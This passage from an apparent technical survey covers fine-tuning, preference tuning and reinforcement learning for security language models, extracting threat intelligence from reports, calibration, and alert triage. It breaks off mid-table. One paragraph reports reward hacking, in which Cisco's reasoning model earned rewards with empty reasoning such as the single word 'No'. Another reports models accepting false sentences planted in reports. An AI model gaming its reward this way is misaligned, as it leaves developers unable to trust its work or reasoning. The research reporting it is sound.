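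Cisco's developers think instruction tuning is the wrong stage for teaching a model new knowledge. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on new facts made models more likely to hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently. This may be because such training rewards the model for specific answers that nothing it learned earlier supports. It may then give equally specific answers to questions the training never covered. Cisco therefore relied mainly on continued pretraining for the security knowledge in its Instruct model. Another reason was that a lot of security data in the instruction set made it hard to tell whether a better test score reflected a more general skill.

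Iyer (2026), in *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale*, reports a small but informative test on a 0.9-billion-parameter model that Iyer had pretrained from scratch on two desktop machines. Iyer trained one version on about 1.07 million rows of general instruction data plus 338 conversations made from 77 advisories by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. These conversations made up about 0.03% of the mixture. Another version had the same training without them.

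The model had too little training on the advisories to learn much from them. On 17 new questions, a language model acting as judge gave the version trained without the advisories an average of 2.06 out of 10 and the version trained with them 2.29. Iyer estimates that the score of a single run is uncertain by about 1.3 points, so this difference means little. The average for looking up techniques by number rose from 0 to 0.4.

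Much more intensive training taught the model only the facts in the training data. Iyer took the version trained without the advisories and trained it further on the CISA conversations and a dictionary of 622 ATT&CK identifiers, with each entry phrased in several ways. After five passes over the dictionary, the model correctly named between 97% and 99.5% of the taught identifiers in the test, depending on the mix of data. It correctly named none of the 50 identifiers that Iyer had held back from training.

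That is no surprise, since nobody can deduce a technique's name from its number. The change in the wrong answers is more worrying, because an analyst would find the new errors much harder to spot. Before this training, the model produced obvious nonsense, such as describing T1558.003 as "Italian care". Afterwards, it answered unfamiliar numbers with the names of real techniques, often ones closely related to the right one.

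Retrieval did not fix the problem. When Iyer placed the correct ATT&CK entry in the prompt, the model used it properly for at most 2 of the 50 identifiers. In about four-fifths of cases, it instead listed technique numbers in the format of the CISA answers. Its average score on general questions also dropped, from 5.42 out of 10 to between 4.31 and 5.15. A larger model would probably make better use of the supplied entry. Still, a team that plans to combine fine-tuning with retrieval should test the two together, because heavy fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to use retrieved text.

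### Preference tuning

Some qualities of a good answer are difficult to specify with a single reference text. A senior analyst may want two lines where a trainee wants an explanation. In preference tuning, the training data contain a request x, a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The usual method in security models is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log (P_θ(y₊|x) / P₀(y₊|x)) − log (P_θ(y₋|x) / P₀(y₋|x)) ] )

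Here P₀ is the model before this stage, the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. At the start, P_θ equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In *CyberGuardian 2*, Paduraru, Patilea and Stefanescu used DPO to build an assistant for SOC analysts from Llama 3.1-8B. GPT-4o wrote security questions, gave four answers to each and picked the best. People then reviewed 30% of the set and marked the answers they preferred. The developers sorted these choices by expertise to produce versions for beginners, intermediate users and experts, but only four of the 83 participants were senior.

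Paduraru and colleagues tested the new assistant by having GPT-4 compare answers to 100 questions. GPT-4 chose the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama's answer over the assistant's in 29% of cases, and the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama's in 61%. The training clearly made GPT-4 more likely to choose the model's answers. But a GPT model had also selected many of the training answers, so GPT-4 may have been favoring the style of GPT models. Paduraru and colleagues did not check in this comparison whether the preferred answers were correct.

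Cisco trained its Instruct model with supervised tuning and DPO, using preference data informed by several rounds of testing with people. Weerawardhena and colleagues compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Cisco's model was more accurate at matching CVE descriptions to CWE classes (69.2%, against 55.8% for Llama) and slightly better at following precise instructions (81.1% against 79.1%). It also scored higher on an automated measure of how often people would prefer its answers (35.5% against 24.5%). However, it scored lower on general knowledge (60.2% against 67.9%), and its accuracy on three broad security exams was about 2 to 4 points lower.

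The team also searched public instruction sets for test questions. It found exact matches for 83% of CTIBench's root-cause questions in Primus-Reasoning, which Yu and colleagues had openly built from the benchmark's tasks. A model trained on that set could score highly on the root-cause task without learning the skill.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The answer to many threat intelligence tasks is an entry in a public catalogue, so a program can check it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this check in training. The model writes its own reasoning and answer, and is rewarded for a correct answer regardless of wording.

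*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) assembles 32,000 training examples for 16 such tasks, including mapping detection rules to ATT&CK techniques and recommending defences against a described attack. For each task, a checking program extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. A single CWE number has to match exactly. An answer with the right technique but the wrong sub-technique earns part of the reward, and the reward for a list of defences rises with its overlap with the official list.

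The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times. It then compares each reward rⱼ with the rest of the group to compute an advantage:

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here, std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

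Suppose the model classifies the flaw in the clinics' portal eight times and gives the correct answer, CWE-78, twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training therefore makes the reasoning that led to CWE-78 more likely, whatever words the model used.

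If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. It also learns nothing when all eight are right, but then there is less left to learn.

Groups with no correct answer are common in this field because many CWE entries rarely appear in public text. If a model answers correctly with probability p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% for p = 0.05 and 92% for p = 0.01. Making twelve attempts instead of eight reduces the 66% only to 54%.

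### How Minerva handles hard prompts

Alam and colleagues add a second form of training for prompts on which none of the eight answers earns the full reward:

1. The software sets the prompt aside and attaches the correct answer to it.
2. Every ten training steps, a slowly updated copy of the model receives the prompt with its answer and writes four short explanations of why the answer is right.
3. Filters discard any explanation that reaches a different answer, gives away that the model knew the answer in advance, or is poorly grounded or badly written. At most one per prompt remains.
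4. The main model trains on the original prompt, without the answer, paired with the surviving explanation. The learning rate is only 5% of the usual one.

The software stops setting a prompt aside once the model begins to solve it unaided. It does not use this procedure for CVSS severity ratings, because a nearly correct rating already earns a partial reward. The model never receives the answer during testing.

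The extra step is essentially instruction tuning on explanations the model wrote itself. It also raises some of Cisco's concern again, because on the hard prompts, which the model cannot yet answer, it learns to justify a label it did not find. The filters can check that the label is correct but cannot guarantee a correct explanation.

### What the method achieved

The researchers tested four general models on 12 security tasks. The table gives the average scores out of 100 before security training, after standard RLVR and after the full method.

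| Model | Before | Standard RLVR | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 42.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

Much of the gain came on tasks that closely matched the training. With the full method, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 37.1 to 61.7 on four of these tasks and from 54.4 to 59.5 on the other eight. The largest improvement was in recommending defences, where the score rose from 6.7 to 42.1.

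Other experiments with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that reinforcement learning suits these tasks better than supervised training alone. Supervised training averaged 52.6 when it used bare answers and 53.7 when it used only the model's own verified solutions. Replacing the explanations with bare answers in the extra step for hard prompts lowered the average by 2.4 points, to 57.8. Compared with bare answers, the explanations clearly improved results on six tasks and clearly worsened them on four.

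These differences come from single training runs. Standard RLVR scored 53.9 with twelve answers per prompt and 56.0 with eight, although more attempts should not lower the score. A gap of two points may therefore be partly luck. The saved version of each model used for testing was also chosen partly using 900 questions that appear in the final tests. This probably raises the trained models' scores relative to the untuned ones, but it affects standard RLVR and the full method alike.

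The results on Qwen3-4B are weak. Almost all of the improvement came from standard RLVR, and some of that was probably the base model learning to produce the required format, since its score on one extraction task rose from 1.2 to 32.4. The additional training on hard prompts raised the average by only 0.4 points. It raised the score for identifying techniques by 5.2 points but lowered the severity score by 8.1 and the score on a general security exam by 5.7. The finished model scored 5.1 on recommending defences, below the base model's 6.5. A small model may not be able to write explanations worth learning from, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

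RLVR also has no direct effect on prose. In GPT-5.2's comparisons of the Llama-3.1-8B versions' written answers, two supervised methods did better than the full method. This kind of training is much harder to apply to compliance writing because a program can check the technique number in the clinics' case notes but has no comparable way to check whether the letter to the regulator is complete and fair.

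### Where security training made models worse

Alam and colleagues also ran the 12 tests on Primus and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. Their average scores were 50.2 and 51.9, compared with 48.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related untuned model. But each scored lower than Llama on four tasks. The table lists every task on which either model scored lower.

| Task | Untuned Llama | Primus | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct |
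|---|---|---|---|
| General security questions (CyberMetric) | 83.2 | 85.9 | 81.3 |
| CVSS severity | 76.0 | 72.6 | 65.8 |
| Finding names of groups, tools and similar items (APTNER) | 33.5 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Identifying malicious addresses, domains and file hashes (LANCE) | 78.2 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| Extracting entities and their relations (AnnoCTR) | 50.7 | 51.8 | 43.5 |
| Extracting entities and their relations (AZERG) | 42.8 | 40.9 | 44.4 |

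The drop of almost 19 points on LANCE matters most, because threat intelligence teams routinely pick out malicious addresses from reports. Security training does not have to cause such a drop, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.2 on the same test after standard RLVR, which did not include this task. One possible explanation is that tuning on conversations makes a model less strict about structured output, and the evaluation counts an answer that its program cannot read as empty.

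The severity result is less certain. Cisco's own comparison found a drop of only 1.3 points for the Instruct model, and a later Cisco evaluation found a gain of almost 3. The prompt's wording and the program that reads the answers evidently affect scores on this task strongly.

### Teaching a model to show its reasoning

Cisco has also used RLVR. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, trained Foundation-Sec-8B to write out its reasoning before each answer so that analysts could audit it. They began with supervised tuning on about two million examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. About a third of the examples covered mathematics and programming, and more than a quarter covered security, including questions about CVE, CWE and ATT&CK entries. Including these questions seems a departure from the caution of the earlier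 Instruct model. They then used GRPO, with five answers per prompt and a reward of 0 or 1.

During reinforcement learning, the model soon learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, because the checking program scored only the final answer. In one case it wrote just the word "No" in the space for reasoning on every prompt. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Yang and colleagues responded by penalising reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive.

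The model also sometimes produced pages of gibberish on tasks where it was weak, and these answers dominated the updates because they contained so many tokens. Averaging the loss within each answer first made every answer count equally and kept the training stable.

The finished model did better than Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct in most of Cisco's security tests. Its F1 on extracting ATT&CK techniques was 0.49, compared with 0.36 for the Instruct model, and its accuracy in classifying recent vulnerabilities was 70.4%, compared with 61.6%. It did slightly worse on two broad security exams. The two models also had different supervised training, so this comparison does not show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

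The penalty ensures that the output includes some reasoning, but it does not test whether that reasoning is sound or whether the answer depends on it. An analyst at the clinics who reads a convincing explanation of why an alert matches T1190 should still check it against the server's logs.

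## Extracting threat intelligence from reports

The analyst at the clinics could load the vendor's findings into his tools because the vendor had supplied a STIX file. But vendors usually publish threat reports as prose, so an analyst or a model has to build such a file from the text.

### From prose to a structured record

The model has to find the attacker, the campaign, the exploited vulnerabilities and the techniques used in the whole report, then replace the report's wording with standard identifiers. It can usually copy CVE numbers from the text, but it often has to infer technique numbers from a description. For example, if the report mentions a malicious link in an email, the model has to recognise this as ATT&CK's Spearphishing Link, T1566.002. Group names are also hard to standardise because vendors use different names for the same attackers. The model then links the entries, for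 example by recording that the group used a certain piece of malware, and a person checks the result.

These records can be large. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) presents 150 hand-coded reports with a total of 4,777 objects and 5,817 relationships, an average of about 32 objects and 39 relationships per report.

Much of the difficulty is deciding what to leave out. Suppose the vendor's report on the clinics' attackers adds that a different group once exploited an older flaw in the same portal. If a model lists the older flaw's CVE number, it has copied the number correctly, but the record now links the clinics' attackers to the wrong flaw. *Time for aCTIon* (2023) pointed out that most benchmarks miss this kind of mistake. They label single words or sentences, so a model gets credit for recognising a name whether or not the name matters to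 the report.

### Short test passages and full reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, argue that earlier work looked good because its inputs were short. Two of the studies they list used sentences of about 20 words and reported precision of 0.83 and 0.89. Another used paragraphs averaging 106 words and reported 0.88. By contrast, the US government's emergency directive on the SolarWinds attack has 1,764 words. Alam and colleagues also trained Minerva mostly on short texts.

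Mezzi and colleagues used 350 full reports, which averaged 3,009 words, with the longest at 21,569. In one of their examples, a model extracted everything correctly from a single paragraph but returned several groups and start dates when given the full report. Comparing these results with earlier studies does not isolate the effect of length, because those studies also used different tasks, models and scoring. A better test would give the same model shorter and longer versions of the same report.

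### Results on 350 reports

The reports cover campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020, and each comes with a hand-checked record in STIX. Mezzi and colleagues used 70% of them, about 245 reports, for examples and fine-tuning, and tested on the other 30%. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, which all date from 2024 and could process the longest report at once. In the prompt, they told the model to act as a threat intelligence analyst, set out the steps and listed the permitted attack vectors, meaning the ways an attacker gains entry. They represented each campaign by the group's name and a start date.

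The table gives F1 with instructions only, then with solved examples in the prompt, then after fine-tuning.

| Extracted item | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's name | 0.87 → 0.84 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.82 → 0.68 |
| Campaign | 0.72 → 0.72 → 0.58 | 0.77 → 0.73 → 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.69 → 0.58 |
| CVE numbers | 0.76 → 0.82 → 0.70 | 0.78 → 0.81 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.85 → 0.70 |
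| Attack vectors | 0.62 → 0.56 → 0.67 | 0.71 → 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.74 → 0.75 → 0.67 |

Given only instructions, the models named the wrong attacker in more than one report in ten. They found 87% to 90% of the exploited vulnerabilities, but about three in ten of the CVE numbers they listed were wrong. Solved examples helped the models with CVE numbers but made them worse at naming attackers.

Fine-tuning lowered all three models' scores for attacker names, campaigns and CVE numbers. Gemini's precision on CVE numbers rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while its recall fell from 0.90 to 0.63, so it missed more than a third of the vulnerabilities. But its score for attack vectors rose from 0.71 to 0.87, the largest gain in the table.

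The size of the training set may explain the mixed results. With 245 reports and 86 groups, it had fewer than three reports per group on average. It had many more examples of each attack vector, because the vectors came from a short list. If so, the study is stronger evidence against fine-tuning on a few hundred reports to identify attackers than against fine-tuning for extraction in general.

The table's fine-tuned scores for GPT-4o and Mistral are identical for every item, as are the underlying precision and recall figures. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of results may have overwritten the other. The drop in GPT-4o's score for attacker names from 0.87 to 0.68 is therefore uncertain. Gemini's drop from 0.89 to 0.80 is safer to rely on because its scores don't have this problem.

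### Recalling facts without a report

Analysts also ask language models what a threat group usually exploits, without supplying a report. Mezzi and colleagues tested this separately by giving the model a group's name and a short description, then asking it for the group's goals, type, country, exploited vulnerabilities and attack vectors from memory.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 0.85 on goals, 0.70 on countries and 0.08 on CVE numbers. Fine-tuning raised the score for goals to 0.96 but lowered the score for countries to 0.60 and for CVE numbers to 0.00. For attack vectors, precision rose to 1.00 and recall fell to 0.09, so every attack vector in the tuned model's output was correct, but 91% of the right answers were missing. The GPT-4o and Mistral columns are identical here as well. Gemini again did better, and its F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.64 for attack vectors and from 0.13 to 0.23 for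 CVE numbers.

These tests are small, covering about 26 groups (30% of 86). But a CVE score of 0.23 is too low to rely on these models for CVE numbers without a report. Supplying a report changes the task, and the same Gemini model, untuned, then scored 0.78 on CVE numbers.

### Asking the same question ten times

An analyst who runs the same report through a model twice may get two different answers. Mezzi and colleagues ran each test ten times with the same seed and a temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token, and computed a confidence interval for each score. The intervals were at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 wide for recall. The widest was for Gemini's recall of CVE numbers, from 0.19 to 0.25.

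The intervals may make the models look more consistent than they are, because they describe the average of ten runs, which varies less than a single run does. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.72 for campaigns with solved examples in the main results, but the interval from the repeated runs was 0.69 to 0.70. An overall score can also stay the same while individual answers change, if the model gets one report wrong in one run and a different report wrong in the next. The clinics need to know how often the same report produces the same list of CVE numbers, which a narrow interval around F1 does not measure.

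Teams can filter results by running the same input more than once. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) ran each input three times and kept only the items that appeared at least twice.

### Confidence and calibration

A SOC has no answer key for a new report, so it may be tempted to accept the answers about which the model is confident and send the rest to an analyst. This works only if the confidence means something. A model is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts n answers into bins by confidence and computes

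ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is the share of them that are right and confₘ is their average confidence. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose a model names the attacker in 100 reports with 90% confidence each time, and 68 of the names are right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.68 − 0.90| = 0.22. Now suppose the model is 90% confident about only 50 of the reports and gets 34 right, and is 60% confident about the other 50 and gets 30 right. The 90% bin still has a gap of 0.22, but the 60% bin has none, so the ECE falls to 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11.

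Mezzi and colleagues measured confidence by multiplying the model's probabilities for the tokens in each answer. These probabilities were available only for GPT-4o, and the table gives its ECE for extraction.

| Extracted item | Instructions only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's name | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| CVE numbers | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
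| Attack vectors | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning made calibration worse for everything except CVE numbers. When the model answered from memory, calibration worsened far more, from 0.15 to 0.91 for CVE numbers and from 0.47 to 0.87 for attack vectors. A fine-tuned model's confidence in a CVE number it recalled from memory was therefore misleading.

Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as overconfident. ECE cannot establish this alone, because it measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. For attacker names, 68% right and an ECE of 0.25 would fit an average confidence of about 93%. For campaigns, 58% right and an ECE of 0.48 would put average confidence above 100%, so either some of those answers were underconfident or the two figures come from different runs. Still, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that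 miscalibrated neural networks are usually overconfident, and it describes methods of adjusting a model's confidence after training, such as temperature scaling.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not be useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the same confidence to every answer. If 68% of its attacker names are right and it always reports 68%, its ECE is zero, but an analyst cannot tell from the scores which names to check.

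### A re-test with the models of 2026

The study is limited by its use of one collection of reports, a few hundred training examples and models that have since been superseded. The reports are also old enough that the models had probably seen many of them in training, which would make the untuned models' results look better than they would on new reports.

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tests two cheap recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on the same collection and split, with the much stronger GPT-6.1-Sol as a comparison. On the test reports, the cheap models found 81% to 98% of the listed items, depending on the type, but their precision was only 0.06 to 0.34. GPT-6.1-Sol found 90% of the listed vulnerabilities, and its precision on them was also 0.06.

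The precision figures from the two studies are not comparable, so they don't show that models have become worse since 2024. Qian counted everything the model extracted as a prediction, while the answer key lists only the main items in each campaign. GLM returned an average of 15 CVE numbers per report, and the key has at most two. Mezzi and colleagues scored more narrowly.

The kinds of error are more informative. Qian had two language models from other companies label a sample of 360 extracted items, then weighted the results to represent the full output:

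- 65.6% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from a different incident;
- 19.9% were relevant to the incident but missing from the answer key;
- 10.0% were correct;
- 1.2% had no support anywhere in the report.

The models hardly ever made anything up. Their largest group of errors came from treating background mentions in a report as things the attackers had used in that incident. The same was true in 30 newer reports from 2022 to 2025, which partly answers the objection that the finding relies on one collection. Language models produced the labels, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

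Some apparent errors come from the scoring. If the answer key lists APT41 and the model outputs Winnti Group, a strict comparison marks the answer wrong, although both names can refer to the same attackers. Accepting such aliases raised DeepSeek's precision on attacker names from 0.39 to 0.57.

The models' stated confidence was nearly useless. It averaged 80% or more, although only 5% to 32% of the answers were right. Asking the model five times and measuring confidence by how often an item recurred worked better. For CVE numbers, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from at least 0.84 to at most 0.21. The recurrence counts also helped prioritize review. In a simulation, reviewing the 20% of CVE numbers that recurred most often covered 96% of the correct ones. For attacker names, however, 11 of the 13 top-ranked items were wrong.

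Recurrence measures whether the model keeps drawing the same answer from the text, but the text can be wrong. Qian inserted one false sentence into each of 45 reports, tying a vulnerability to the incident. DeepSeek accepted it in 95.6% of cases and GLM in all of them, usually with high confidence. An honest mistake in a vendor's report or a false report planted by attackers could have the same effect.

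Qian did not fine-tune any model, so the re-test leaves open whether tuning a current model on more reports would help.

### Why techniques are harder

Researchers have studied how to extract techniques from reports much more than how to extract attacker names, but their results are hard to compare. Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 works on extracting techniques in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge") and found that nearly every team had used its own data and its own list of techniques. They therefore rebuilt the 16 underlying methods and tested them on two public datasets. The methods are of three kinds: rule-based searches for indicative words, classifiers built on models such as BERT, and generative models, here Llama 3.1-8B.

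Classifiers and generative models did best when researchers gave them a list of the techniques that could appear, as most published tests do. When any ATT&CK technique could appear, which is more realistic, the rule-based search beat both. Performance generally fell as the number of possible techniques grew. The likely reason is a shortage of training data, since public datasets are small and cover only a fraction of ATT&CK, while rule-based search needs no labelled examples.

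Büchel and colleagues found that fine-tuning the generative model worked better than putting examples or retrieved descriptions in its prompt. But starting from a security version of BERT rather than a general one did not consistently improve their classifiers. Retrieval also worked less well on whole documents than on single sentences. This is more direct evidence that length matters, because the model and the datasets were the same. A search based on a long report has to cover dozens of behaviours rather than one.

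However, a single sentence is sometimes too short to identify the technique. ATT&CK has one technique for modifying the Windows registry (T1112) and another for using registry keys to start malware automatically (T1547.001). A sentence about a changed registry key could fit either, so the analyst has to read on to learn what the change was for. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity for Attack Technique Extraction* (2026) points out that human experts also disagree over such cases. This disagreement limits how meaningful any score can be.

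Büchel and colleagues concluded that the methods were not reliable enough to run without supervision. They suggested a rule-based search as an assistant that misses little, or a fine-tuned classifier for teams that follow a fixed list of techniques. Because they tested only one small generative model, their results do not show that word rules would beat the best models of 2026. Vasan and colleagues found that language models outperformed rules on a related task, identifying techniques from logs of what malware did in a test environment. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 achieved an F1 of 0.71 or 0.72, while a public library of detection rules managed 0.16. All three models still missed masquerading, in which malware poses as something legitimate, in some logs that clearly recorded it.

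### Combining several reports

Analysts rarely depend on one report about a major attack. In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) ran 29 of the same methods on 90 reports about the SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j campaigns. For each campaign, they pooled all the techniques that a method found across the reports. The generative methods had a median F1 of 60.1%, up from 47.7% in the earlier single-report tests, while the classifiers' median fell from 59.3% to 41.5%. The reports also differed between the two sets of tests, so pooling does not account for all of the change. The best F1 was 78.6% for SolarWinds but only 54.9% for XZ Utils.

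Most methods improved little after 5 to 15 reports. The most useful reports tended to be long and technical, even though they were harder to read. A long report gives a model more chances to confuse one incident with another, but it also describes more of what the attackers did.

Haque and colleagues also measured how the errors would affect a defender. They mapped the correct techniques to the security controls that protect against them, then counted how many of these controls a defender would identify from each method's output. The totals for the three campaigns add up to 105 controls. The table shows how many of these Llama 3.1-8B covered.

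| Contents of the prompt | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 62 | 35 |
| Report and solved examples | 41 | 56 |
| Report and retrieved ATT&CK entries | 78 | 60 |
| Report, examples and retrieved entries | 62 | 71 |

Fine-tuning helped in the two set-ups with solved examples and hurt in the two without them. The best result came from the untuned model with retrieval. This is another reason to test tuning and retrieval together, as Iyer's small experiment suggested. The training data came from a different collection of reports, which may explain why tuning looks worse here than in Büchel and colleagues' study. The measure also favours models that list too many techniques, since extra techniques can only add controls. Büchel and colleagues noticed that Llama sometimes got stuck in a loop and listed every ATT&CK number.

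### Invented identifiers and wrong attribution

Qian found that the models very rarely invented items, because they were mostly copying them from the report. The risk of invention is greater when the model has to supply an identifier itself. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) describes a report on the Lyceum group that ended with a table of eight techniques. The researchers removed the table and asked a language model to identify the techniques from the text. It returned 11 identifiers, two of which were in the table. Some of the other nine might have been defensible readings of the text, but an analyst would have had to check each one.

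A model can also attach the wrong name to a real identifier. In an example from *CyberThreat-Eval*, a model labelled T1556.004 as a way to bypass Windows' User Account Control, but the number refers to tampering with authentication on network devices. Software that reads only the number would file the behaviour under network devices, while a person who reads only the name would look at Windows.

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could identify a CVE number from a description and write a description from a CVE number. It named the right CVE for 94 of 100 real advisories. But when given advisories it had written from CVE numbers, it returned the original number in only 1% of cases. The advisories it wrote looked realistic but evidently did not describe the right flaws.

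Attackers often hide addresses in scrambled code, and a model that cannot decode them may invent them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested five models on such code. Gemini invented 4.8% of its indicators, while the other four stayed below 0.25%. Many of the invented indicators were private network addresses, which organisations use internally, so an automatic blocklist built from them could cut off the defender's own machines.

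A wrong attribution is harder to catch than a wrong number because the wrongly named group usually exists and often appears in the report. If the clinics' record names a spy agency instead of a criminal gang, the analysts may look for quiet, long-term access when they should be preparing for extortion. Somebody has to check the passage to see whom the vendor blamed, because a database lookup can't correct this error.

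### Checking the record

*TRACE-CTI* (2026) argues that an analyst cannot tell from a high average score whether a particular entry is right. The average itself depends heavily on the rule for matching a model's answers to the answer key. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, give the example of a model that extracts "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike" where the key says "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon", which some evaluators would accept and others would not. They scored one fixed set of answers under different rules and got F1 values from 0.16 to 0.70. Only five of the 12 systems and benchmarks they examined had published their rule in enough detail for others to apply it. A team choosing a product should therefore score the candidates itself, on its own reports and under one rule.

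Programs can catch some of the errors in a record. The checks Hakim and Song used reject empty fields, badly formed addresses, links between incompatible object types and ATT&CK numbers that do not exist. They also compare each claim with the passage the model cites for it. In seven set-ups, these checks never lowered precision for models that ran on a provider's servers, but they lowered it for every model that ran locally. Hakim and Song had developed the rules on the output of strong models. Weaker models more often gave an otherwise correct item the wrong type, and the rules then rejected it. A SOC that runs a small specialised model on its own machines would need to adjust such rules before using them.

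The system in *CTI2TTP* (2026) first proposes many possible techniques so that it misses few, then tests each one against a specific passage in the report. The analyst can then check each claim by reading a few lines instead of the whole document. This works only if the passage supports the claim. In Qian's test, the evidence the models cited closely matched their answers in only 24% to 40% of cases, partly because reports describe techniques in everyday words and the models answer with official names.

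The last step is to write the findings as a STIX file. Vasan and colleagues gave three models written findings from four intrusions and asked for one file per intrusion. Standard software could read every file, and the files included all the techniques and indicators. The models also correctly classified 19 of 21 programs as either malware or a legitimate tool that the intruder had misused. The links between objects were much less accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 found 34 of the 38 correct links but produced 48 in total. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 found all 38 but produced 67 and 73 respectively. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of the links were false, such as a file's fingerprint attached to the wrong program. A format check doesn't catch these errors, so Vasan and colleagues suggest that every link include the finding it is based on, which the recipient can check before acting.

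## Sorting alerts and investigating incidents

Analysts usually don't look at a closed alert again, so the number of real attacks whose alerts an assistant closes matters more in triage than its overall accuracy.

### From alert to verdict

For the clinics' alert about the command shell, for example, the assistant receives a structured record with the time, the server's name, the rule that fired and the process that launched the shell. This is rarely enough for a decision, since an administrator's maintenance script could produce the same record.

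The assistant therefore gathers context, such as what the server is for and whether anyone had planned work that night. It then queries the logs, usually through a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from the whole organisation and makes them searchable. It might search for other alerts from the same server in the past hour, then for all traffic to the unfamiliar address. Developers call an assistant that chooses its own queries an agent.

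The model's final output is a verdict, an explanation and often a confidence score. Ordinary software then applies the team's thresholds. It might close an alert if the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9, and escalate everything else.

*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the security company CrowdStrike. A detection tool had raised an alert about possible process injection into PowerPoint, meaning that malware might be hiding inside the program. The model classified the alert as "benign". Its reasoning was that a standard Windows service had launched PowerPoint in the normal way and that the same activity was common on other machines. A second model estimated a 0.99 probability that this classification was correct, which was high enough to close the alert automatically.

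### Why accuracy misleads when attacks are rare

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. An assistant closes 90% of the false alarms and 35% of the attacks.

| | False alarms | Real attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Closed by the assistant | 882 | 7 | 889 |
| Left for analysts | 98 | 13 | 111 |

The assistant has removed 89% of the work. Its accuracy is 89.5%, lower than the 98% it would get by closing every alert. Of the alerts it closed, 99.2% were harmless, which looks safe, but 98% of all the alerts were harmless to begin with. The team has missed seven attacks, which can't be seen from any of these percentages.

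A balanced test can also overstate the share of remaining alerts that are real. If 500 of the 1,000 alerts were attacks, the same assistant would leave 325 attacks and 50 false alarms, so 87% of the remaining alerts would be real, compared with 12% in the table above.

### SIABench: the evidence comes with the alert

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 135 network alerts as part of a benchmark called SIABench. For each alert, the model received a recording of network traffic and tools for examining it, and had to decide whether the alert was real. The alerts came from two datasets, one split evenly between real alerts and false alarms and the other made up mostly of false alarms. The table shows how many alerts each model classified correctly.

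| Model | Even set: attacks (of 50) | Even set: false alarms (of 50) | Uneven set: attacks (of 5) | Uneven set: false alarms (of 30) |
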